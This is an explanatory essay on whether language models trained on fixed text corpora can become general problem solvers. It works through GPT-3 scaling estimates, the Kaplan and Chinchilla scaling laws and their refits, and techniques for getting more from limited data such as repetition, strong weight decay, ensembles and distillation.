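# Can a model trained only on fixed, pre-recorded data become a general problem solver?

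## What is the dispute, and what do "offline" and "fixed data" mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts text. Its developers set those numbers by running the network over text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. The text exists before training starts, and nothing the network does adds to it. Since 2020 researchers have disagreed about how far this kind of training can go. Some expect that a large enough network trained on enough text would become a general problem solver, roughly one that could handle most of the intellectual tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones. Others think something more is needed, but disagree about what.

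GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, made this a practical question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that it could answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic, given a handful of examples in its input and no training aimed at those tasks. Two months later Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, asked in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* what would happen if somebody built a much bigger one. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but hadn't noticed. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending something like $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. On those figures, they could immediately afford a successor 100 to 1,000 times larger. Jones thought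 it plausible that a model at the upper end of that range would be obviously superior to humans across a wide range of economic activities, but allowed that it might be "merely HyperGoogle".

Jones's proposal increases the training text along with the model, so it avoids one objection, that such a model would overfit. That objection would apply if the model had far more adjustable numbers without a matching growth in text, because it would then memorise its training data and do worse on everything else. The post assumes that the data a model needs grows with the square root of the computing power used to train it, so a thousandfold increase in computing power takes GPT-3's 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10 trillion. Jones estimated that the world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words, which is right if the average book runs to more than about 77,000,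 and "would be surprised" if data turned out to be the constraint. This estimate is loose, because a company may not be able to get all those books as clean text.

A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* made a better-aimed version of the argument. The commenter agreed that a much larger GPT was possible but argued that the limit that mattered was data, not computing power. OpenAI's own researchers expected their trend line for improvement to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a million billion operations per second for a day), and GPT-3 had already used about 3,600. Jones conceded that this design might not have much further to go, but suspected that the limit came from the short text samples in the underlying experiments and not from language itself. Nine months later, with no public project near 100 times GPT-3's computing, Jones called the post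 "shrill" and admitted misjudging how hard it is to persuade people with large budgets, but this did not resolve the argument about data.

Part of the trouble is that "fixed data" has two meanings. It can mean that the data was recorded beforehand and doesn't respond to the learner, or that the amount of data can't grow. Jones's 10 trillion tokens would be fixed in the first sense, but they'd be over thirty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A larger dataset would reassure someone who only worries about running out of data, but not someone who believes that recordings are the wrong kind of data to learn from.

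### How a GPT-style model learns

Training starts with a corpus, a large body of text that the developers collect and clean. They set aside a small part, the held-out data, which the model never trains on. A program then cuts all the text into tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The network takes in a stretch of tokens, up to 2,048 in GPT-3, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start with random values, so the probabilities are useless at first. The training program looks up which token came next in the text and computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability was one half, and 4.6 nats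 if it was one in a hundred. An untrained network starts at about 10.8 nats per token, the loss from spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary.

The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would have made the loss smaller, and nudges every parameter a little that way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Each nudge averaged over a batch of about 3.2 million tokens, so training took roughly a hundred thousand nudges. The training is offline in the sense that the network's predictions don't affect the text it is given. Whatever it predicts at a given point, the next token in its input is the one the human author wrote.

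An epoch is one full pass over a body of text. Brown and colleagues had about 500 billion tokens available for training GPT-3 and drew more heavily on the sources they judged to be of higher quality. The run completed 3.4 epochs over Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens but less than half an epoch over the 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so it didn't use all the text in its own corpus.

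Researchers hold out some data from training to detect memorisation. A model could lower its training loss by storing passages word for word, but that would not help it predict text outside its training data. So when people say a model improved, they mean that its loss on held-out text fell.

### Overfitting and diminishing returns

Gwern Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that simple networks become more capable mainly by growing, points out that GPT-3 did not run into the "diminishing or negative returns" that many people had expected. With diminishing returns, the loss on unseen text keeps falling as the model grows or trains longer, but by less and less. Overfitting would produce negative returns, where the loss starts to rise past some point.

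A hypothetical example of overfitting is a large network trained on ten pages and tested on an eleventh. For the first few passes, the loss falls on all eleven pages. After a few hundred passes, the network has memorized the ten pages and its training loss is close to zero, but its loss on the eleventh has risen again because it now gives high probability to continuations that occur only in those ten. Something close to this happened when Kaplan and colleagues cut their dataset by a factor of 1,024, to about 20 million tokens. An epoch then took only 40 updates, overfitting set in very early, and the formula that fit all their other runs well did not fit this one.

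With diminishing returns, by contrast, each doubling of a model's size still lowers the loss, but by slightly less than the one before. In the same experiments, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided there was plenty of data. Starting from a loss of 3.00, three doublings give 2.85, 2.71 and 2.57. If the amount of text stays the same, the gains shrink faster and eventually run out.

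The two are easy to mix up because Kaplan and colleagues describe diminishing returns under the heading "Universality of overfitting". There they measure how much higher a model's loss is than the loss the same model would reach with unlimited data. That gap can widen while the loss itself is still falling. They also stopped each run once the loss on test text stopped falling, which is ordinary practice and prevents most of the harm that overfitting could do. With that procedure, they expected larger models always to do at least as well as smaller ones. By their fit, a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Jones's square-root rule follows from the same fits, so the 10 trillion tokens were already an estimate of the data needed to keep overfitting under control.

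GPT-3 showed little sign of the problem. Brown and colleagues found a gap between training loss and held-out loss, but it hardly widened with model size or training time, and they attributed most of it to the held-out text being harder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-3 saw most of its training text less than once on average and so had little opportunity to memorise it. A far larger model trained repeatedly on the same tokens would have much more.

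### Three things that "offline" runs together

People who say that a system can't be general because it is "offline" may be making any of three complaints. The first is that it learned from a recorded corpus. The second is that it never practised, meaning that it never learned from the results of its own attempts. The third is that its weights (parameters) are frozen after training, so nothing it encounters in use changes it permanently.

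A system can have one of these properties without the other. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, practised extensively against versions of itself, but its weights were frozen when it faced people. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a recent essay, criticizes it for this. In the essay's thought experiment, human players work out how AlphaStar plays over a month of matches and go from losing to winning, because it isn't continually learning and would learn more than 2,500 times too slowly if it were. Conversely, a developer could update a language model every night on the day's news, so that its weights never froze, without the model ever having tried to do anything.

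| | GPT-3 (2020) | A frontier model (2026) | A person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns from a recorded corpus | Yes, and from nothing else | Yes, to begin with | A little, through reading and watching |
| Practises | No | Yes, after the corpus stage | From birth |
| Weights frozen in use | Yes | Yes, as a rule | No |

Models have changed in the middle row. Developers still begin with a corpus, but then set the model problems, score its attempts and adjust the weights towards whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), thinks most people have quietly given up the strong form of the belief in pure prediction because of what reinforcement learning has achieved. Because current models also practise, a success by a 2026 model is poor evidence about what a corpus alone can teach, and a failure by GPT-3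 is weak evidence about models that practise. In one borderline case, a developer has a model write thousands of solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. The result looks like an ordinary dataset, but it counts as practice because the model made the attempts and their outcomes determined which ones were included.

The bottom row has hardly changed. A product may store notes from one conversation and feed them into the next, but the weights stay the same until the developer trains a new version. A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a single input. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% from the passage alone and 86% when its input also included solved examples, with no change to any parameter. This is called in-context learning, and people disagree about how much it can achieve. In the 2020 post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*,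 Steve Byrnes accepted that a transformer, the kind of network GPT-3 is, can quickly change its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. But he thought this "only takes you so far", because an insight has to get into the weights before the model can build on it. Byrnes had very low confidence in the whole argument at the time, and has since warned readers not to assume that it still represents his view. The same disagreement came up again in 2022 over Gato, a DeepMind model trained on recordings of many different tasks.

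For the person, the striking difference in the top row is quantity. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child hears at most about 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day, and calls even that figure ludicrously high. GPT-3's training text was nearly 3,000 times longer. But the child also spends those four years grabbing, dropping and asking for things, and keeps learning afterward, so the comparison can't show which of the three differences is responsible for the gap.

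### The claims inside the objection

Even the simplest objection, that there isn't enough text, depends heavily on what the model is meant to do. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Will scaling work?* estimated that training an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Jones had seen no shortage, but was considering a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's computation. That is about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 300 million times fewer than Patel's figure. Models have since reached Patel's standard with far less than he estimated.

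Other doubts would remain however much text a model had. Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits. Their training objective gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and they suggested that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions. They proposed reinforcement learning as one remedy. In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a perfect predictor would be more formidable than any of the people it predicts. Millidge replied in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* that this may be correct without leading directly to superintelligence.

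The objection that "a model trained on fixed data can't become general" therefore contains at least five claims, and any of them could be true while the rest are false:

- There is too little text in the world to make a much larger model worth training.
- A model can become very good at predicting what people wrote without becoming able to solve problems that nobody has written about.
- A learner that only watches never finds out what its own actions would have led to, so it can't learn to act well.
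- A model that imitates its data can't become better than the people and programs that produced it.
- A system whose weights no longer change can't learn anything new, however much it learned before they froze.

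## What would happen to GPT-3 made a thousand times larger on the same data?

A GPT-3 made a thousand times larger would have 175 trillion parameters. Trained on the same 300 billion tokens, it would have nearly 600 parameters per token. Nobody has built such a model, but a scaling law gives an estimate of how well it would predict text. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to model size and amount of data. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and then extend it to larger ones. The best-known scaling law gives a loss of about 2.00 nats per token for GPT-3 and about 1.95 for the larger model. If the same computing power were split equally between increasing model size and adding text, the loss would be about 1.80.

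### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their law to runs with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the dataset, the law is:

L = [(Nc/N)^(p/q) + Dc/D]^q

The fitted values are p = 0.076, q = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. Nc and Dc only set the scale, and they depend on how the program splits text into tokens. If the model is enormous, the first term in the bracket vanishes and the loss depends only on the amount of data, while with unlimited data it depends only on the size of the model. Otherwise, the larger term dominates, so adding more of whatever is already plentiful does little. The formula allows the loss to approach zero as both grow, but "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" notes that the loss must level off somewhere, because nobody can predict natural language perfectly.

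A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation C is roughly 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, and doubling either N or D doubles C. According to the 2020 results, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, since in the same fits the loss falls faster with data than with size. The results still favour size because larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

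GPT-3's developers followed this advice, and other laboratories followed their example. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, which made it three times GPT-3's size on slightly less text. So for about two years the industry was testing, on a much smaller scale than a thousandfold, what happens when models grow and their data doesn't.

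### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for their data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also found a flaw in the earlier experiments. Developers normally shrink the updates to the parameters during a run, on a schedule that should match its length. The 2020 team used one schedule for every model, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they were, and contributed to the team's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

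With the schedules matched, the best policy was to double the tokens for every doubling of the parameters. This worked out to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher.

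The formula they fitted has three separate terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "she opened the". A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to represent every pattern in the language, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. B/D^b is the loss added when the model has seen too little text, and it shrinks as D grows. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

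### Working the example

For GPT-3, N is 1.75 × 10^11 and D is 3 × 10^11.

- N^0.34 is about 6,650, so the size term is 406.4 / 6,650 = 0.061.
- D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 410.7 / 1,635 = 0.251.
- The loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002.

GPT-3's shortage of data therefore added about four times as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters. Multiplying N by 1,000 divides the size term by 1,000^0.34, or about 10.5, which leaves 0.006. The data term stays at 0.251, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.006 + 0.251 = 1.947. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would have a loss of 1.941, so the thousandfold increase achieves nine-tenths of the reduction possible from size alone.

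Splitting the same increase in computation evenly multiplies both N and D by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. The model then has 5.5 trillion parameters and trains on 9.5 trillion tokens. The size term falls to 0.019 and the data term to 0.095, which brings the loss to 1.804. This reduction is more than three and a half times the reduction from increasing size alone.

The loss is a logarithm, so these differences are larger than they look. A loss of 2.00 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5%, on geometric average over the text. The larger model trained on the same data would reach 14.3% and the evenly scaled model 16.5%, while the floor corresponds to 18.5%. These figures don't show how much ability such gains would bring.

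The original constants were not exactly right. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. One cause of the difference was that the original data exponent, 0.2849, was printed as 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the original fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit, as the Chinchilla team confirmed.

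| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 times the parameters | 175 trillion | 300 billion | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 times the tokens | 175 billion | 300 trillion | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Both times 31.6 | 5.5 trillion | 9.5 trillion | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |

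The refit barely changes the predicted loss for the enlarged GPT-3, but it lowers the value of data, which the published constants exaggerate. Under those constants, putting the whole increase in computation into more text is slightly better than splitting it between text and model size. They also imply an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit favours an even split and a ratio of about 20. The published constants also predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for the enlarged GPT-3, which would take more than 500 times as much computation to train. The refit predicts a lower loss for the enlarged GPT-3, but only by 0.02.

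Later work has mostly supported the 20-to-1 rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, by as much as 15% for some models, but that the ratio stayed near 20 when the fit was repeated with all three ways of counting.

The shape of the formula is less certain than the ratio. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that adding separate terms for size and data works well in the middle of the range but is off by several percent where size and data are most out of proportion. In their measurements, increasing both together helps more than the separate terms predict. They instead raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, well below one on their main datasets, which predicts large runs better. The correction is small on the original Chinchilla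 measurements.

An error of several percent matters a lot for the enlarged GPT-3, though, because 3% of a loss of 1.95 is about 0.06, as large as the whole predicted gain. If size and data reinforce each other, a formula that ignores this will also tend to be too optimistic about a model that has far more of one than the other.

### Why the formula can't test for overfitting

In the Chinchilla formula, increasing N shrinks A/N^a and changes no other term, so the predicted loss can't rise for any choice of positive constants. The example would therefore show diminishing returns whether or not a real model of that size overfits. The replacement law from Videau and colleagues has the same property.

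The training runs behind the formula also couldn't have revealed overfitting, because Hoffmann and colleagues had more text than any run used and their models saw new text throughout. They fitted the formula to the training loss, which is a fair substitute for the loss on held-out text when the model has never seen the next batch before. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) has since added a penalty term that can make the predicted loss rise. The term applies only to repeated data, however, so it is zero for the enlarged GPT-3, which would read its 300 billion tokens once.

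The Chinchilla formula may be unreliable for a model this large trained on so little data, because it fits worst when there are few training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found a handful of runs in the Chinchilla data with losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar computing power. The five worst had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the enlarged GPT-3 would have 0.0017, over 200 times fewer. The researchers could not explain the poor runs and left them out of the main fit. Those runs used fresh text, so repetition can't be the cause, and the problem might have a simple fix.

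The 2020 law is better suited to this question because Kaplan and colleagues trained models repeatedly on small fixed datasets. They found that the loss varied by about 0.02 between identical runs with different random starting values. Their rule for keeping the penalty from limited data within that range was D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. By this rule, GPT-3 would have needed about 1 trillion tokens, but it had 300 billion. A model a thousand times larger would need about 173 trillion.

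Their formula also estimates how much the shortage of data would raise the larger model's loss. It puts GPT-3's loss at 1.66 and the larger model's at 1.53. (These can't be compared directly with the Chinchilla figures, since the two teams used different text and different tokens.) With unlimited data the larger model would reach 0.93, so the shortage raises its loss by 65%. By the 2020 paper's definition that is severe overfitting, but the larger model would still predict unseen text better than GPT-3 does.

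That result depends on stopping training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, as in the 2020 experiments. It also applies the formula to a model over 100,000 times larger than any in those experiments. The fits suggest that the larger model would more likely be better than GPT-3 than worse, but they are weak evidence so far outside the tested range.

### The breakdown predicted near GPT-3

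The commenter who told Jones that data was the real limit was relying on a contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own results. One of their fits gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of computing power, C, by following the advice to spend mostly on model size. This loss falls as C^-0.050. Another fit gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach from a given amount of text. Under the same advice, the amount of text grows slowly, at about C^0.26, so this second loss falls only as C^-0.03.

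The first curve starts higher but falls faster, so the two must cross. Beyond the crossing, the recipe would predict a lower loss than any model could reach by training on the text. The paper puts this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. It conjectures that a transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in natural language. It also warns that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Solving the equations with the paper's rounded values puts the crossing closer to 100,000 petaflop/s-days.

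Training GPT-3 already took more than a third of the compute in the central estimate for the crossing. A successor trained with a thousand times as much compute would use 3.6 million petaflop/s-days, far past the crossing on either calculation.

Gwern Branwen argued in the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang?* that this was a weak reason to expect a halt. The crossing could lie anywhere from 10,000 to about a million petaflop/s-days, and since GPT-3 was still exactly on the trend, a later crossing was more likely than an earlier one. GPT-3 also read twice as many tokens at a time as the models in the 2020 experiments, and a longer stretch of text gives a model more to learn from. Better designs than GPT-3's already existed. In one informal test, a model called XLNet had matched a GPT-3 model with more than ten times as many parameters.

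Another of Branwen's replies supports the sceptics. The 2020 paper treated it as a paradox that a model might overfit without seeing the same data twice. Branwen didn't find this strange, because web text is messy and repetitive even after cleaning. If the same licence notice appears on ten thousand pages, the model trains on it ten thousand times in a single pass over the corpus. The larger model could therefore overfit to some of its text in one epoch. The argument doesn't establish how much harm this would do, and GPT-3 itself showed little sign of any. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen took GPT-3's steady improvement as a reason to scale to trillions of parameters.

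Later in 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a clearer account of the contradiction in *the scaling inconsistency*, drawing on a newer OpenAI paper. A larger model learns more from each token the first time it sees it, and at first, making the model larger takes less compute than training it for longer. But once a model learns nearly everything it can on the first pass, only more data will improve it. On the newer paper's graphs, the full GPT-3 was already close to that point. Nostalgebraist expected developers to start putting resources into data instead of size, and doubted that training on text alone would remain productive much past GPT-3, because there didn't seem to be much more good text to find.

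The 2020 paper correctly forecast that its way of dividing computing power between model size and data would stop working, and GPT-3 was near that point. But the paper mistook the crossing for a possible limit of language, when it came from giving large models too little data. If tokens grow with the square root of computing power (C), as the Chinchilla results recommend, the limit that data sets on loss falls at about C^-0.048, almost as fast as the trend itself, and the crossing moves far away.

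### What developers did instead

Training computation grew more slowly than Jones had feared. The largest training run listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) is Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, used somewhat less than a hundred times as much as GPT-3.

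The balance between size and data changed much more. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is 2.3 times GPT-3's parameters, 52 times its tokens and about 120 times its computation. Meta had gone past 20 tokens per parameter to almost 40, which makes sense for a company that expects heavy use, since a smaller model costs less to run.

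Developers of the strongest models rarely publish how much computation they used, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used more than a thousand times as much as GPT-3. That increase took nearly five years, growing about fourfold a year, though Jones thought a large company could afford it immediately.

There is enough text to train the evenly scaled model in the worked example. It needs 9.5 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 was already trained on more than that. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

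Whether there is enough text for a much larger model depends on how the model grows. There was enough for a thousandfold increase in computing power, divided sensibly between parameters and data, but there is probably too little for a thousandfold increase in parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 175 trillion parameters would require 3,500 trillion tokens, more than ten times Epoch AI's central estimate of the supply. The supply of good text is also smaller than that total. Lovelace and colleagues write that data has already replaced computing power as the bottleneck, because developers filter out much of what they collect and specialised fields such as mathematics have far less text to begin with.

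Nobody ran the fixed-data experiment at the frontier, because by 2022 the scaling laws suggested it would waste money. Some later models have a trillion parameters or more, but many of these use only a small part of the network for each token, and their developers trained them on far more text than GPT-3 had. The nearest real test is Megatron-Turing NLG, which has three times as many parameters as GPT-3. The Chinchilla formula gives it a loss of 1.99, only about 0.01 lower than GPT-3's.

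## How much more can be learned from a corpus that cannot grow?

Several groups have run small versions of the enlarged GPT-3 experiment because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training grows fourfold. The simplest use of the extra computing power is to train on the same text again, which the worked example did not allow. Estimates of how much this helps differ widely. For a corpus of GPT-3's size, endless repetition is equivalent to having 16 times as much text under one published scaling law, and about twice as much under another.

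### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, for anything from one epoch to 1,500. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, D′, which is how many fresh tokens would have lowered the loss as much:

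D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant, about 15.4, that they fitted to their runs. At that value, each pass over the text is worth about 6% less than the one before, so four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. This result led to the rule of thumb that four epochs on the same data are nearly as good as one epoch on four times as much.

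If each pass is worth 6% less than the last, endless repetition can't be worth more than U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the original text. Repeating GPT-3's 300 billion tokens could therefore never be worth more than about 4.9 trillion tokens of new text, while a thousandfold increase in computing power, split evenly between model size and data, would require about 9.5 trillion.

With the published Chinchilla constants, having half the tokens raises the evenly scaled model's loss by only about 0.02 nats, because the returns on data are small by then. For GPT-3 at its original size, sixteen passes over its corpus would lower the loss from about 2.00 to 1.88, or to 1.93 with the 2024 refit of the constants. Making the model a thousand times larger and training it on the corpus once would give 1.95 with either set. So by these formulas, repeating the corpus lowers the loss more than enlarging the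 model does, and it takes about a sixtieth of the computing power.

Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way. Once a model is larger than the Chinchilla rule would make it for its corpus, each additional batch of parameters counts for less. This discount is much steeper than the one for repeated text, and Lovelace and colleagues give its constant as 5.31. The rule gives 15 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens, so the ceiling is 15 × (1 + 5.31), or about 95 billion effective parameters. GPT-3 already has 84 billion effective parameters, and a version a thousand times larger would gain only 11 billion more. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised developers to add epochs faster than parameters.

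Neither discount can make the predicted loss go up, but the actual loss sometimes rose. Models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and left most such runs out of the fit. They expected the problem to be prevented by suitable regularisation (any method that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely).

### When the loss rises, and how to stop it

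Kim and colleagues tested that expectation. They fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on computing power. With standard settings, their models overfit as sceptics had predicted a giant GPT would. A model with 300 million parameters improved for a number of epochs and then got worse on held-out text. Even when they tuned the number of epochs separately for each size, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in size never improved the loss by as much as 0.1 nats.

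The remedy was weight decay, a setting that developers often leave at 0.1, the value in the GPT-3 paper. At each update, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss and also shrinks each one slightly towards zero. The fraction removed is the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 removes one part in 10,000 per update, and a weight decay of 3.2 removes about one part in 300. A parameter can then stay large only if adjustments based on the training text keep restoring it. A pattern that occurs in thousands of documents restores it constantly, while an oddity found on one page does so only when the program trains on that page again.

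Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and epochs at each size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2, over 30 times the usual value, for 600 million and 1.4 billion. The best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8. With these settings the loss fell at every step up in size, closely following

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The best loss they could get from the standard recipe was 3.75.

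These models were in a similar position to GPT-3, at a smaller scale. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens suit a model with 10 million parameters, so these models were 15 to 140 times too large for their text. GPT-3 was about 12 times too large for its own. Starting from roughly GPT-3's proportions, a ninefold increase in size lowered the fitted loss by about 0.3 nats, though these models made 8 to 16 passes over their text and GPT-3 made one. On the same curve, any increase in size beyond 1.4 billion parameters, however large, would lower the loss by less than 0.04 nats.

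The enlarged GPT-3 would be over 11,000 times the Chinchilla-optimal size for its data. That ratio is about 80 times the largest Kim and colleagues tested, and the model would train on 1,500 times as much text as theirs. If their curve held that far, the extra size would improve the model very little, but wouldn't make it worse.

Masking is a newer form of regularisation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in the input and trained the model to predict the next token, alongside ordinary training on the intact text. Memorising a passage helps the model less when parts of it are hidden. Added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The same model's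 score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, which is only five points above guessing.

Their experiments also bear on diffusion language models, which learn by filling in random blanks and had looked much better than ordinary models at reusing text. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model reached 3.60 on the same small corpus and an ordinary model reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. Most of the reported advantage had come from poor settings for the ordinary models.

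### Many models from one corpus

Kim and colleagues got still more from their 200 million tokens by training several models instead of one large one. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the text. To predict the next token, the developer runs all of them and averages their scores. Averaging weakens what one model memorised by accident, because the others mostly haven't memorised it, and preserves the patterns that all of them found. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model would approach at infinite size. A large ensemble works best when each member is overfitted. Training the members for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay makes each one worse alone but improves the ensemble.

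If both the number of models and their size went to infinity, the estimated loss would be 3.17. Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or just over a billion tokens, to match that. This estimate depends on several layers of curve-fitting. To match the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text, and to match the best single model it would need 2.09 times as much. The standard recipe could already repeat its text, so these gains are in addition to any from repetition.

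Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, but distillation avoids most of the extra compute. The ensemble generates text, and a new, smaller model trains on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. A model with 300 million parameters trained this way reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble of eight and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the corpus alone.

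Kim and colleagues also used a single model to teach a newly initialized model of the same size, and the student outperformed its teacher. This was possible without new information because an ordinary training run extracts only part of what a corpus contains, which left more for the student to learn. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the student combines its teacher's knowledge with what it learns from its own initialization, like an ensemble of two models.

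The gains also appeared on tests of ability. On three sets of questions about elementary science and everyday physics, the best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best model from the standard recipe. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

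The slowrun benchmark, from the research group Q Labs, is a contest to learn as much as possible from a fixed corpus. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power, and the lowest held-out loss wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an ensemble of eight models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 epochs, did as well as an ordinary recipe would with about ten times as much text. Their own method did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 12.9 times as much. It repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves a copy of the model at each low point, so one run yields dozens of models. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it, and a small held-out set determines how much each copy counts in the average.

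A model with 1.8 billion parameters is 360 times the Chinchilla size for 100 million tokens, so careful training now works with models far larger relative to their data than those Kim and colleagues tested. The returns are still shrinking, however, as going from 256 to 960 total epochs improved the loss by only 0.016 nats.

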